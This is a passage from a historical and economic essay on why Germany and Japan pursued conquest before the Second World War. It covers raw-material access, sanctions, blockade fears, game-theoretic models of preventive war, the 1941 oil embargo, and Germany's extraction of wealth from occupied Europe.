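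The committee also estimated that colonies produced only about 3 percent of the world's commercially important raw materials. Rubber, palm oil and copra (dried coconut) were the only ones that came from colonies alone. The estimate was a strong reply to Germans who wanted their old colonies back, but it left out self-governing dominions such as Australia and Canada. Mulder notes that Australia, New Zealand and South Africa together supplied three-quarters of the world's raw wool in 1936. A small share of total value could also include a material that industry could not do without, as the committee acknowledged in the case of rubber.

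The committee traced the shortage of money to several causes. Foreign lending had stopped, so debtor countries could no longer cover a trade deficit with new loans. Tariffs and quotas reduced what they could sell. But the committee also thought some of them had made their own position worse. Exchange controls raised prices at home and frightened off lenders, and overvalued currencies made exports expensive. Countries short of foreign exchange were spending it on materials for weapons, and the committee thought that if a political settlement allowed them to disarm, they would immediately find it easier to pay for imports. The Soviet expert wanted the report to name armaments and aggression as the main cause, and his separate statement was printed with the conclusions. No other member, including the Japanese expert, added one.

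The committee was not neutral, because several members came from colonial powers, which had a reason to play down the value of colonies. In a 1937 document published by the U.S. State Department, an American official suspected that the British might want the report to deal only with superficial complaints about who owned the materials and to avoid trade discrimination, which he considered the real grievance. The finished report did discuss discrimination, but it only expressed the hope that governments would consider relaxing their trade preferences where these caused difficulty. That December, *The Raw Material Problem* (1937), in the British weekly The Spectator, said that access to raw materials "presents little difficulty."

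Still, Japan's trade supports the committee's view of supply. American scrap sales to Japan more than doubled between 1936 and 1939, and Australia and France stopped selling it iron ore only after Japan had invaded China. In peacetime, then, countries rarely refused to sell Germany and Japan raw materials. The barriers to their exports were real, but Germany did much to cause its own shortage of foreign exchange.

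The committee did not address a cutoff in war. It decided at the start not to discuss withholding materials to discourage aggression.

### Sanctions on Italy and the fear of a cutoff

By then the League had tried sanctions once. Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, and on November 18 most League members stopped lending to Italy, buying its goods and selling it certain materials. The ban on sales left out oil, coal and steel, and Britain and France kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

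The sanctions did not save Ethiopia, but Mulder argues that they badly frightened the other governments that wanted to overturn the postwar settlement. The sanctions drained Italy's gold and foreign currency and brought the country close to a financial crisis. Mussolini later told Hitler that if the League had added oil to the sanctions, he would have had to retreat within eight days.

German foreign ministry officials suspected that some governments were using Italy as a trial run for a conflict with Germany. Three days after the sanctions began, Hitler warned the French ambassador that they would make every state try harder to become self-sufficient. In December even Schacht, who wanted Germany to export more, endorsed a "defensive autarky" against future sanctions in a speech. Mulder thinks this made it hard for him to object when Hitler put Göring in charge of raw materials and foreign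 exchange the following April. In the meantime the Soviet Union had stopped shipping oil to Germany, saying Germany had not paid enough. The published version of the Four-Year Plan warned that a "peaceful" blockade could endanger Germany as much as a war.

Imported petrol was far cheaper than synthetic fuel, so spending on synthetic fuel is a good indication of which countries feared losing their imports. Britain built two large plants but by 1938 had decided to rely on imported oil, which its navy could protect. Germany, Italy and Japan invested heavily in synthetic fuel, although they were poorer than Britain.

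Mulder describes a vicious circle in which the threat of sanctions encouraged conquest and conquest made sanctions more likely. Italy is his clearest example. After 1935 it tried to replace imports of coal, oil and wool, but three years later it was still importing six times as much coal as it mined. It took iron ore from Spain in return for helping Franco in the civil war, and in 1939 it seized Albania, where an Italian company was pumping oil. When Italy entered the world war in June 1940, it had about a month's supply of oil in stock.

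The argument is weaker for Germany. Hitler had wanted Russian land since the 1920s, and Mulder says only that the sanctions hastened existing plans. The sanctions were also a response to an invasion, so Germany had little reason to expect them if it attacked nobody. Even when Hitler sent troops into the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, British officials advised their government against sanctions, because Germany was the world's third-largest importer and losing its business would hurt world trade far more than losing Italy's had.

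None of this could have reassured a government that was planning a war. Hitler told his commanders that he worried more about the safety of Germany's shipping than about foreign exchange. If he meant it, lower tariffs and a cheaper mark would not have changed his mind.

### The case for trade, as contemporaries made it

Norman Angell, an English journalist, had made the most famous argument against conquest a generation earlier in *The Great Illusion* (1910). He wrote that an industrial country could no longer enrich itself by taking another's territory, because most modern wealth consists of operating businesses and debts that people expect others to honor. If a conqueror annexes a province and respects its property, the inhabitants still own everything, and the conqueror's citizens are no richer. If it confiscates their property, trade and credit collapse, and its own banks suffer too because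 banks lend across borders. As evidence, he pointed out that investors trusted the bonds of small, weakly defended countries such as Belgium and Norway at least as much as those of the great powers.

Angell argued only that war would not pay, though people often remember him as having predicted that it would not happen. His argument was about wealth, whereas the planners in Berlin and Tokyo were thinking about power. An army that seizes a tank factory can use the tanks even if bond prices fall.

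The argument also does not deal with blockade, as Angell knew. Mulder lists him among the liberals who foresaw in the 1910s that fear of blockade could unsettle the peace. By 1936 Angell thought that no country could still defend itself alone, and that peaceful states should pool their economic power against aggressors. "Sanctions, if certain and effective, mean peace," he wrote. This was consistent, since a country that kept the peace would have nothing to fear from sanctions. But German and Japanese officers gave the same economic pressure that he hoped would make trade safe as their reason for not relying on trade.

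In Japan, the journalist Ishibashi Tanzan made the case with trade statistics. In the summer of 1921 his magazine, the *Toyo Keizai Shimpo*, called on Japan to give up Manchuria, grant independence to Korea and Taiwan, and surrender its special privileges in China. According to *Releasing Overseas Territories Increases the Status of Japan in the International World* (Suzumura, Yoo and colleagues, 2011), he pointed out that Japan's trade with the United States, India and Britain was 2.7 times its trade with Korea, Taiwan and the leased territory in southern Manchuria, and that Japan bought more iron and coal from the Americans and the British than from China.

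Ishibashi did not think colonies relieved overpopulation either. Japan's population had grown by about 9.5 million between 1905 and 1918, while only 0.8 million Japanese had moved to the colonies. He also rejected the claim that colonies protected Japan, arguing that it would have fewer wars to prepare for if it had no colonies to defend. His predecessor at the magazine, Miura Tetsutaro, had warned in 1913 that holding Manchuria would require a navy to match Britain's and an army to match Russia's, and that Japan could afford neither.

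These arguments appealed to national interest. Ishibashi wanted Japan to sell more in China, and he complained that Britain demanded open trade there while keeping others out of India. Another Japanese writer, in Teaching American History's *The Problem of Japan*, argued that the Western powers should either divide territory more fairly or stop excluding Asians from what they held, so at least some Japanese would have accepted access instead of land.

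The public was hard to persuade. According to Masuda Hiroshi, a scholar of Ishibashi's work, many Japanese regarded Manchuria as sacred ground for which the country had spent 2 billion yen and lost 100,000 lives. Ishibashi's figures also predated the tariffs of the 1930s and measured peacetime trade. An officer planning for total war could accept them all and reply that the countries Japan traded with most were the ones most able to ruin it.

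### Schacht's agreements and their limits

Schacht's bilateral agreements came closer to answering that objection, because many of them were with neighbors. Germany could get grain and oil from Romania, copper and iron ore from Yugoslavia, and livestock and bauxite from Hungary. The goods came by rail or along the Danube, where the British navy could not stop them.

The main limit was that trade between the two sides had to balance. By 1937 the countries of southeastern Europe were not buying enough German goods to pay for everything German heavy industry wanted from them. They held back because they also needed raw materials from overseas. The League of Nations committee explained that such countries had once bought these materials by selling food to their neighbors for money they could use anywhere. A Yugoslav mill that needed American cotton could not pay for it with a clearing credit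 in Berlin. Germany had the same problem with rubber and cotton, because the Balkans could not supply nearly enough of either.

The agreements did more for Germany's security in peacetime than in war. Mulder calculates that by early 1939 synthetic plants could meet a third of Germany's peacetime demand for oil, and that Romania could just about supply the rest. Military operations would raise demand by 60 percent, so the same supplies would cover only about five-eighths of it. Trade with the Soviet Union, which became important after the pact of August 1939, could fill part of the gap, but only while the two countries stayed at peace.

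The model by Bonfatti and O'Rourke also helps explain why a country might reject even profitable trade. In it, each unit of output requires one unit of industrial capacity and one unit of raw materials. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rising country has a capacity of 100 but only 60 units of its own materials. It can produce 100 if it imports the rest, but only 60 under blockade. Some years later its capacity has reached 150 and its own materials 62, while the leading naval power's output has grown from 100 to 110. The rising country now produces more than its rival in peacetime, but under blockade it would produce only 56 percent as much, down from 60 percent. Trade has made it richer but weaker relative to its rival in a long war, so if it expects to fight eventually, it has a reason to fight early. The leading power could promise never to exploit this weakness, but nothing would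 force it to keep the promise.

In the model, trade can be profitable for both countries and still fail to prevent war, but the model assumes that they have a serious quarrel and that neither can join the other's side. Japan's internationalists and Stresemann had thought their countries could reduce the danger by cooperating with the powers that controlled the seas.

### West Germany and Japan after 1945

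Defeat forced both countries to try buying what they needed. Japan lost its empire and kept little more than the four main islands to which Ishibashi had wanted to limit it. Germany lost its eastern provinces, where about 9 million people had lived in 1939, and the Cold War cut West Germany off from the rest of the country. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per head grew by about 5 percent a year in West Germany and 8 percent in Japan between 1950 and 1973, enough to triple it in West Germany and raise it nearly sixfold in Japan.

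Some of this growth was recovery from the war. According to a commentary on the economics site VoxEU, German industry had about 20 percent more plant and equipment in 1945 than in 1936, despite the bombing, so output could rise quickly once the railways, the currency and foreign trade were working again. The commentary attributes much of West Germany's boom in the 1950s to reconstruction. Millions of Germans expelled from eastern Europe also supplied labor. Growth rates alone therefore exaggerate how well a country could do by trading.

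A more serious objection is that the United States protected both countries after the war, and its navy guarded the routes by which their oil arrived. The Marshall Plan gave western Europe dollars to buy scarce materials, on condition that governments opened up their trade. According to VoxEU, the political conditions did more good than the money. Japan could sell to the large American market, although fourteen countries, including Britain and France, at first refused to apply the new international trade rules to Japanese goods when Japan joined the system in 1955. Germany and Japan had no such help in 1935, when no great power was offering to defend their imports and most were closing their markets.

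The postwar record is therefore poor evidence that Germany or Japan could have traded safely in the 1930s unless both they and other countries had changed their policies. It is much better evidence that they did not physically need more land. West Germany had less farmland per person than the Germany that Hitler had said could not feed itself, and it paid for imported food by selling cars, chemicals and machinery.

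## Why did they attack powers stronger than themselves?

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, while it was still fighting Britain. Japan attacked the United States in December, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and no Japanese army could reach it. Some Japanese leaders recognized the danger. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) quotes Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who devised the attack on Pearl Harbor, as predicting in October 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times in a war with America.

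Leaders in both countries justified these attacks less by their present strength than by the prospect of being weaker later.

### Windows

Van Evera uses "window" to mean both a closing opportunity to attack and a growing vulnerability to attack. A state that expects its relative power to decline far enough faces both at once. Some windows come from slow trends, such as economic growth, and others from a sudden mobilization or a change of allies.

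Van Evera gives several reasons why a declining state may still attack early, even though its rising rival has an equally strong reason to keep the peace for now. The rising state can offer generous terms, but the declining state will be unable to enforce them once the balance has shifted. The rising state also tends to hide its grievances to avoid provoking an early attack, which makes them harder to settle. And the declining state is in a hurry, so it may break off talks before they produce anything.

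How much a shift in military strength matters depends on the offense-defense balance. Suppose a state goes from having half its rival's forces to having twice as many. If an attacker can win with less than twice the defender's forces, the rival can conquer the state before the shift but is vulnerable to conquest afterward, so it has good reason to strike early. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, neither side can conquer the other before or after the shift, so the rival has no opportunity to lose by waiting.

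In 1933 Britain and France together spent about twice as much on defense as Germany, and Hitler talked constantly of peace. Germany overtook them in 1935 and by 1937 was spending twice as much as they were. But Britain and France had about 50 percent more industry than Germany (17 percent of world manufacturing in 1929, compared with 11.1 percent), so Germany's lead would not last once they rearmed in earnest. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that conditions were better than they would be in two or three years.

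A state that expects to lose a military advantage does not always go to war. Between 1950 and 1954 the United States built up a lead over the Soviet Union that it expected to lose. President Eisenhower briefly wondered whether he had a duty to start a war while he could still choose the moment. American policy became more aggressive in Berlin, Korea and Indochina, but the United States did not attack. Van Evera argues that it held back because war looked very destructive and because the Soviet Union was expected to catch up but not pull ahead. Japan in 1941 expected to end up far behind its opponent.

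Van Evera also thinks that leaders see windows far more often than they exist. He thinks the German windows of 1939–1941 and the Japanese window of 1941 were too small to make an attack worthwhile.

### When a rising country has reason to strike first

Theories of war between rising and established powers usually predict that the established power will attack before its rival catches up. Bonfatti and O'Rourke wanted to explain why Japan, the rising power, attacked the Western powers instead.

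In their model, a leading country and a follower dispute a prize, such as influence over a region, that has some value in every period. They can divide the present prize by agreement, but neither can bind itself to a division of future ones. If they fight, the winner keeps the prize for good, though the war destroys part of its value. The follower's chance of winning is its share of the combined armies:

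follower's chance = follower's army ÷ (follower's army + leader's army)

If each army has a strength of 50, the follower's chance is 0.5. If the leader's army grows to 200 while the follower's stays at 50, the chance falls to 0.2.

The follower has a reason to strike if it depends more and more on imported raw materials and the leader can blockade it. Under blockade, it can equip its army only with its own materials. Its chance of winning is then proportional to the square root of the product of two ratios, its industry relative to the leader's and its own materials relative to the value of the prize. If the first ratio grows by half while the second falls by half, the product falls to 0.75 of its old level, and a chance of 0.5 becomes about 0.43, even though the follower has been catching up economically.

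Suppose, with invented figures, that the prize is worth 100 now and 400 later, that war destroys a tenth of its value, and that the follower's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 now to 0.2 later. If the follower fights now, it can expect half of 450, or 225. If it keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most the whole present prize, or 100, now. Later, the leader will offer only what the follower could then expect to win by fighting, which is 0.2 × 360, or 72. Peace yields at most 172, less than the 225 expected from war, so the follower attacks.

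| What the follower can expect (invented figures) | Chance falls to 0.2 | Chance stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 225 | 225 |
| Its share of the later prize | 72 | 180 |
| Peace, if it also gets the whole present prize | 172 | 280 |

This war destroys 50 and each country can expect only 225 from it, so both would do better to take 250 each in peace. But under that deal the leader would have to give the follower 150 of the later prize, when the follower could by then expect to gain only 72 by force. The leader can promise the 150, but nothing will make it keep the promise.

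If the follower's chance of winning stays at 0.5, peace can yield up to 280, and the follower will accept any offer of 45 or more now. With these figures, war becomes unavoidable only if the later chance is below about 0.35. The follower may also expect more from war than from peace when its odds today are poor. If its chance is 0.3 now and zero later, it can expect 135 from war and at most 100 from peace.

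A blockade also hurts civilians, especially when a country imports more. The follower may therefore attack early to avoid a more harmful war later, even if its chance of winning stays the same. The leader could sometimes prevent this by giving up its ability to blockade, but if the follower is growing quickly, the leader would then face a stronger rival without that weapon. Bonfatti and O'Rourke note that such a concession was unthinkable for Britain during Germany's naval buildup before 1914.

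### Germany's attack on the Soviet Union

In Germany's case, Bonfatti and O'Rourke treat the Western powers as the leader and eastern Europe as the source of materials. After its pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939, Germany could buy much of what Hitler had planned to conquer. In 1940 the Soviet Union supplied 74 percent of Germany's imported phosphates, 67 percent of its imported asbestos and 34 percent of its imported oil, and the British navy could not stop these deliveries.

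This trade reduced the danger of a blockade, but it left Germany dependent on Stalin, who had already stopped oil shipments once in the 1930s. Hitler assumed the Soviet Union would break the pact once its army had recovered from Stalin's purge of the officer corps in 1937–1938. In late 1940 he argued that the German army would be at a high point the following spring and the Soviet army at a low one. He also expected the United States to enter the war by 1942 and wanted to defeat the Soviet Union before then.

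Hitler's aim in invading the Soviet Union fits the model, in which a state seizes a supplier to escape a blockade. The campaign itself fits less well, because seizure in the model is easy and certain to succeed. The invasion immediately ended Soviet deliveries, so Germany gave up supplies it was already receiving for a chance to take more.

Hitler had wanted Russian land since the 1920s, when Germany had no window of opportunity to exploit. Van Evera concedes that Hitler's ideology predicts the invasion of the Soviet Union as well as his own theory does. He thinks windows better explain the attacks on France and Britain, which Hitler's ideology did not treat as main targets. It seems that ideology made Hitler want war with the Soviet Union and the window helped determine when he attacked. Hitler also did not believe he was attacking a stronger power, because he thought the Soviet army would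 collapse. The Japanese, by contrast, knew that the United States was stronger.

### American fears and southern Indochina

American officials also believed that each conquest by the Axis, the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan, would make the next one easier. Record describes a widespread fear in Washington that the loss of Southeast Asia would weaken Britain's war against Germany, threaten India and Australia, and make Japan less dependent on American supplies.

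The German invasion of the Soviet Union made these fears more urgent. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes American concern that Japan would attack the Soviet Union from the east and the Axis would then control all of Europe and Asia. In September 1941, American military planners warned that a victorious Germany would prepare to conquer South America and defeat the United States. A German conquest of South America now seems far-fetched, since Germany could not cross the English Channel. But a Soviet collapse looked quite possible that summer and would have freed most of the German army.

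Japan's leaders spent the last week of June arguing about what to do. The foreign minister, Matsuoka Yosuke, wanted to join the attack on the Soviet Union. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, so President Roosevelt could follow the dispute. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, the conference held before the emperor on July 2 decided that Japan would keep negotiating with the United States but also go ahead with its plans to dominate Indochina and Thailand, even at the risk of war with Britain and America.

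On July 19 Japan gave the French government at Vichy what amounted to an ultimatum over southern Indochina. On July 24 Roosevelt proposed making Indochina neutral and guaranteeing Japan equal access to its food and raw materials. The proposal failed, and Japanese troops moved in the next day. Southern Indochina gave Japan air and naval bases within reach of Singapore, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies.

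Japan probably could have obtained Indochina's rice and rubber without sending troops. It wanted bases there to help it make further conquests, which is why Washington took the move so seriously.

### The asset freeze and the oil

Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on July 26, against the advice of Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy. A Japanese importer now needed both an export license from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend any of the frozen dollars.

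Roosevelt did not intend to stop all trade. According to Record, he told a cabinet member that he would put a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then." Since October 1940 he had been warning that a complete oil cutoff would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies. But the officials who handled the applications wanted a harder policy. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, and Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, used the new procedure to refuse every Japanese request.

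Roosevelt learned that no oil was leaving for Japan only after he returned from meeting Winston Churchill in August. He let the embargo stand, and historians are unsure why. Record suggests he may have feared looking weak or decided that Japan would move south whatever he did. Monteiro and Debs date a complete oil embargo to July 25, which makes the policy look more deliberate than it was.

Britain and the Netherlands also froze Japanese assets, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade. The American cutoff alone removed roughly 70 percent of Japan's oil supply, and Japan would have had to seize any other convenient source.

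Japanese officials gave different estimates of how long the oil in storage would last:

| Official | When he spoke (1941) | Months of oil left |
|---|---|---|
| Nagano Osami, chief of the naval staff | Soon after the freeze | 18, for the fleet in wartime |
| Suzuki Teiichi, head of the Planning Board | September 6 | 9 or 10, even with strict limits on civilian use |
| Tojo Hideki, prime minister | November | 24, until the armed forces had none |

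The figures differ partly because the officials were counting different uses. Record estimates that the stocks would have lasted 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, and much less if Japan mounted large operations. By any of these figures, the navy would have had trouble leaving port if it had waited a year or two.

In the summer, Admiral Nagano saw Japan's oil shortage as a reason to avoid war. He told the emperor that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory before the oil ran out, and he advised leaving the alliance with Germany and coming to terms with the United States. By September 3 the same shortage had led him to argue that Japan had a chance to win if it fought at once, because "we are getting weaker" while the enemy was getting stronger.

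Japan had other reasons to attack soon. It had begun a secret naval buildup in 1937, and in late 1941 it briefly had the stronger fleet in the Pacific. New American ships would erase this advantage between 1942 and 1944. American reinforcements in the Philippines were due to reach full strength early in 1942. Japanese planners also wanted to attack during the winter, when the Soviet Union would find it hard to invade Manchuria.

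Morton describes a Japanese plan to get the United States to negotiate without conquering it. Japan would seize Southeast Asia and a belt of Pacific islands, fortify them, and supply itself with the captured oil and other materials until the Americans agreed to talks. The army could spare only 11 of its 51 divisions for the southern campaign because it needed the rest elsewhere, mostly in China and Manchuria. The plan depended on Americans growing tired of a long war, and Record adds that many Japanese thought them too soft and divided to fight one.

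According to Record, Japan's leaders held months of agonized debate before deciding to go to war. Van Evera finds that in that time the top policymaking group never seriously discussed Japan's chances of winning a war with the United States and Britain. At one meeting at the end of October, two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days, even if they had to meet all night.

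### Did the embargo create the danger that Japan feared?

Japan's leaders decided to move south more than three weeks before the American freeze on Japanese assets, and they accepted the risk of war when they did. Prologue Magazine, published by the U.S. National Archives, rejects the claim that the freeze and the American terms of November drove Japan to war. In its account, Japan's high command already wanted the resources of Southeast Asia, and Roosevelt could not find a way to stop it.

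Record agrees that Japanese aggression was the root cause, but he thinks the embargo provoked Japan rather than restrained it. The United States wanted Japan to leave its alliance with Germany and withdraw from both Indochina and China. Japanese leaders feared Washington would next demand that they give up Manchuria and perhaps Korea. Record argues that no great power would have accepted such terms, and that the United States would have gone to war if another country had done the same to its economy.

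But at least one senior leader was prepared to consider concessions. In mid-October Prime Minister Konoe urged Tojo, then army minister, to give way temporarily over troops in China to avoid war with America. Tojo refused, Konoe resigned, and Tojo took his place. The choice was terrible for an army that had been fighting in China for four years, but the alternative to war was giving up conquests, not national extinction.

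On November 20 Japan offered to leave southern Indochina at once if the United States restored trade, supplied oil and stopped interfering in Japan's dealings with China. Secretary of State Cordell Hull thought accepting these terms would be close to surrender. Admiral Stark and the army's chief planner still favored some temporary agreement, because they needed time to reinforce the Philippines and help Britain. Their reasoning was sensible, but it also shows why Japan would find a truce hard to trust. Tojo had warned in September that the Americans would use any agreement to build up strength and then attack. Hull dropped the idea of a temporary agreement after China and Churchill objected.

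On balance, the embargo was a response to a danger that Japan had created, but it made that danger much more immediate. Japanese officers had long feared that an enemy would cut off their imports in wartime. The embargo did so in 1941, while Japan and the United States were still at peace, and it set a date by which Japan had to fight or give way. The partial embargo Roosevelt intended would have given Japan less reason to hurry. Van Evera thinks that if the two countries had avoided war until the spring of 1942, they might never have fought, because by then Germany looked much less likely to win. But Japan might have used the time to stockpile more American oil and attacked anyway.

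### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) offers a broader explanation of cases like Japan's. According to Snyder's summary in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), Copeland argues that trade can encourage either peace or war, depending on what states expect of future trade. A country that relies on imports has a strong reason to stay at peace if it expects them to continue, but a reason to fight while it still can if it expects to lose them.

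Copeland applies this argument to the Russo-Japanese War, both world wars and the Soviet Union of the late 1980s, which became more conciliatory as it hoped for more trade. A review in Law & Liberty describes his idea of a "trade security spiral." A state sends forces abroad to protect its access to markets or materials, and others see the move as aggression. If they respond by restricting trade, the first state has even more reason to send forces. Japan and the United States followed this pattern closely in 1940 and 1941.

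The theory also covers the United States. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of Copeland's work on American foreign policy, he explains the growth of American power in the Second World War mainly by the need to keep world markets open against an Axis that might dominate Europe and Asia.

Bonfatti and O'Rourke consider Copeland's argument the closest to their own. It differs mainly in starting from a state's expectations, which their model derives from growth, import dependence and the leader's power to blockade. Monteiro and Debs also object that Copeland does not trace expectations to objective features of the international system. Japan's case poses a further difficulty for his argument, because its gloomy expectations resulted partly from its own policy. American oil kept flowing for almost ten years after Japan invaded Manchuria and stopped only when Japan moved within reach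 of the Dutch East Indies.

### Monteiro and Debs on weakness

Monteiro and Debs argue that a weak country can have a reason to attack even if it is growing stronger. In their model, the weaker country invests in its economy, and a stronger country then uses its power over trade and finance to take part of the proceeds. The weaker country's share depends on how well it would do in a war. Since it expects to lose some of what it produces, it invests too little, which economists call a hold-up problem.

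Suppose an investment produces 20 times its own square root (the figures are invented). A country that keeps all its output will invest 100, produce 200 and gain 100. A weaker country that expects another to take four-fifths of its output will invest 4 and produce 40, so the two countries together gain 36. The other 64 is lost because the weaker country invests so little. In the model, war breaks out if this loss is greater than the combined cost of fighting. The winner can then invest without worrying that anyone will take the proceeds.

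The weaker the country, the smaller the share it keeps and the more it loses. According to Monteiro and Debs, the risk of war is therefore greatest when the weaker country has no large sphere of influence and no international institutions restrain the stronger one. Both conditions held in the 1930s.

One paper puts Germany's economy at 43 percent of the size of America's in 1938, up from 31 percent in 1929, and Japan's at 23 percent in 1940, up from 15 percent in 1929. It concludes that both countries went to war while they were rising. Starting in 1929 exaggerates the rise, since the Depression hit the United States especially hard. By 1941 American rearmament was also shifting the military balance against Japan. Japan's leaders, including Nagano, talked much more about losing strength than about investments they could not make. That evidence fits Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model better.

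Monteiro and Debs also apply their theory to Germany's declaration of war on the United States, which its alliance with Japan did not require. Hitler already thought this war was coming. The United States was arming Britain, and in September Roosevelt had announced that the navy would shoot at German warships on sight in the western Atlantic. After Pearl Harbor, Hitler expected the Americans to concentrate on the Pacific for a while, and he saw this as an opportunity.

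Monteiro and Debs trace this to a fear that the United States would always use its economic power to hold Germany back. The argument is strained, because by December 1941 the British blockade had already stopped most of Germany's overseas trade, leaving the Americans little to withhold. Roosevelt had also offered in April 1939 to discuss trade if Hitler promised not to attack any of more than thirty named countries. Monteiro and Debs reply, correctly, that nothing could have bound Washington to generous terms, but Hitler never tested the offer.

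### What the models leave out

Bonfatti and O'Rourke acknowledge the limits of their model, which has two competing countries with one quarrel and treats each government as a single rational person. But Japan's army and navy had different enemies in mind, and Konoe and Tojo disagreed about whether China was worth a war with America. Several leaders also cared about honor, which is hard to express as a share of a prize. Shortly before Pearl Harbor, Hara Yoshimichi, president of the emperor's Privy Council, argued that giving in would throw away everything Japan had won since its war with China in the 1890s.

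Contempt distorted judgment on both sides. Many Americans thought the Japanese too backward to be a serious threat. Acheson believed that any rational Japanese would expect an attack on the United States to end in disaster, so he saw little danger in cutting off Japan's oil. The attack did end in disaster for Japan, but the risk did not deter its leaders.

These models also start from an existing dispute, so they can help explain why Japan fought the United States over East Asia in 1941, but not why Japan wanted to dominate East Asia.

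Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model omits the decisions of other countries, and that omission matters most here. Its resource-rich country makes no decisions, and nobody joins the war after it starts. In the invented case above, the follower and the leader each have an army of 50. If the attack brings in a third country with an army of 50, the follower's chance of winning drops from one-half to one-third. War then yields 150 instead of 225, which is less than the 172 it could have had from peace. The attack is a mistake, even though the follower was right that its strength would decline.

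### The coalition

In the summer of 1940 Britain had no allies on the European continent. Record thinks its only hope of survival was for the United States and the Soviet Union to enter the war, which depended on serious mistakes by Germany and Japan. Both countries made such mistakes within eighteen months.

Other powers were slow to balance against the Axis before the attacks of 1941. The Soviet Union was still selling oil to Germany when the Germans invaded. The United States was arming Britain, and it had sent bombers to the Philippines and kept its Pacific fleet at Hawaii to deter Japan, but it had not gone to war. Van Evera attributes part of the delay to Hitler's early success in hiding his aims. The delay helped Germany take most of Europe while its enemies were not acting together.

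Japan had hoped that its pact with Germany would keep the Americans out by threatening them with war in two oceans. Morton judges that the pact had the opposite effect and became another obstacle to a settlement. Record adds that it led hardliners in Washington to see Japan's move south as part of a joint Axis campaign to conquer the world. Once Japan had attacked and Germany had declared war, Roosevelt no longer had to persuade Congress to fight either of them.

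By Monteiro and Debs's figures, the German and Japanese economies combined were about two-thirds the size of the American one. This comparison is rough because the figures are for slightly different years, and it leaves out Italy and the conquered territories. The gap between Japan and the United States was even wider in industry. To match the United States alone, Germany and Japan would have had to conquer enough to raise their combined output by about half, and they were also fighting Britain, the Soviet Union and China.

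## How much did Germany gain from the lands it conquered?

By the end of 1941 Germany controlled countries whose combined economies had been about twice the size of its own in 1938. If it could have drawn on all of them as heavily as it drew on Germans, it would have fought with more output behind it than the United States had before the war. It never came close to that, but it took enough to cover more than a quarter of its war spending. Most of this came from western Europe rather than from the eastern land that Hitler had wanted since the 1920s.

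### Liberman's estimate

Liberman examined six of Germany's conquests: the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Norway, Denmark and Bohemia-Moravia, the western part of Czechoslovakia. He estimates that between their surrender and March 1944 Germany extracted an average of 33 percent of their prewar output a year, after he subtracted the costs of occupation. Germany mobilized an average of 52 percent of its own prewar output in 1940–1943. Dividing the first kind of figure by the second gives the cumulativity of each conquest, meaning how much its economy added to the war effort compared with a German economy of the same size:

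| Conquest | Net extraction (percent of prewar output) | Cumulativity |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Belgium | 44 | 0.85 |
| Average of the six | 33 | 0.63 |
| Denmark | 19 | 0.37 |

Van Evera, who relies on these figures, compares them with what the Allies raised at home. Britain mobilized 50 percent of its prewar output in the same four years, and the United States mobilized 67 percent in 1942 and 1943. Relative to the size of the economies involved, Germany therefore extracted about two-thirds as much from its conquests as Britain raised at home, and about half as much as the United States did.

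These comparisons are rougher than they look, because the home figures are gross while the figures for the conquests are net of the cost of garrisons. All of them are also shares of prewar output, but during the war output rose in some countries and fell in others. American output rose by 72 percent between 1940 and 1945, so the United States could spend 67 percent of its prewar output on the war and still have plenty left. Output in the occupied countries fell. If it fell by a quarter, 33 percent of prewar output was 44 percent of wartime output.

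German provinces also supplied soldiers, but Germany could seldom trust conscripts from conquered ones. The ratio therefore somewhat overstates how valuable a Dutch province was to Germany compared with a German one.

The evidence comes largely from records of payments. Buchheim (1986), in *Die besetzten Länder im Dienste der deutschen Kriegswirtschaft während des Zweiten Weltkriegs*, published a German wartime report from the files of the American military government. It covers what the occupied countries had paid by the end of March 1944, when Liberman's figures also end. Such accounts record money well but are poor records of property that soldiers took directly, such as a cow from a farm.

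### How Germany took the output

German troops looted weapons, metals and other stocks as they advanced, and Göring encouraged them. But factories could not run without materials, and Germany soon found that it could get more by leaving factories open and taking part of what they made.

Germany extracted wealth from the occupied countries mainly by charging them for their own occupation. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White describe the French case in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (2006). In 1940 Germany demanded 20 million marks a day, or 400 million francs, far more than its troops in France cost. The Banque de France, the central bank, credited the money to a German account, and German officials used it to pay French firms for goods in ordinary francs. A French finance inspector later wrote that the Germans had always paid correctly, but "with the money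 that they stole from us."

Germany also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least 50 percent. This made French goods cheap for anyone with marks to spend.

Exports to Germany went through a clearing account of the kind Schacht had used in the 1930s. The Banque de France paid French exporters and received a claim on Germany in return. In peacetime, some countries that had built up too many such claims chose to sell less to Germany, but France no longer had that choice. By the end of 1943, Germany owed France 118.8 billion francs through clearing, or about 6 billion marks at the official rate.

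The French government at Vichy had to keep all this new money from driving up prices. It froze wages, controlled prices, rationed goods and pressed banks and savers to buy government bonds. Taxes covered about 30 percent of the bill, borrowing 36 percent and new money 34 percent. The payments grew as the war went on:

| Year | French payments to Germany (billions of francs) | Share of France's output that year (percent) |
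|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from the armistice in June) | 82 | 20 |
| 1941 | 144 | 37 |
| 1942 | 157 | 37 |
| 1943 | 274 | 55 |
| 1944 (until the liberation) | 206 | 28 |

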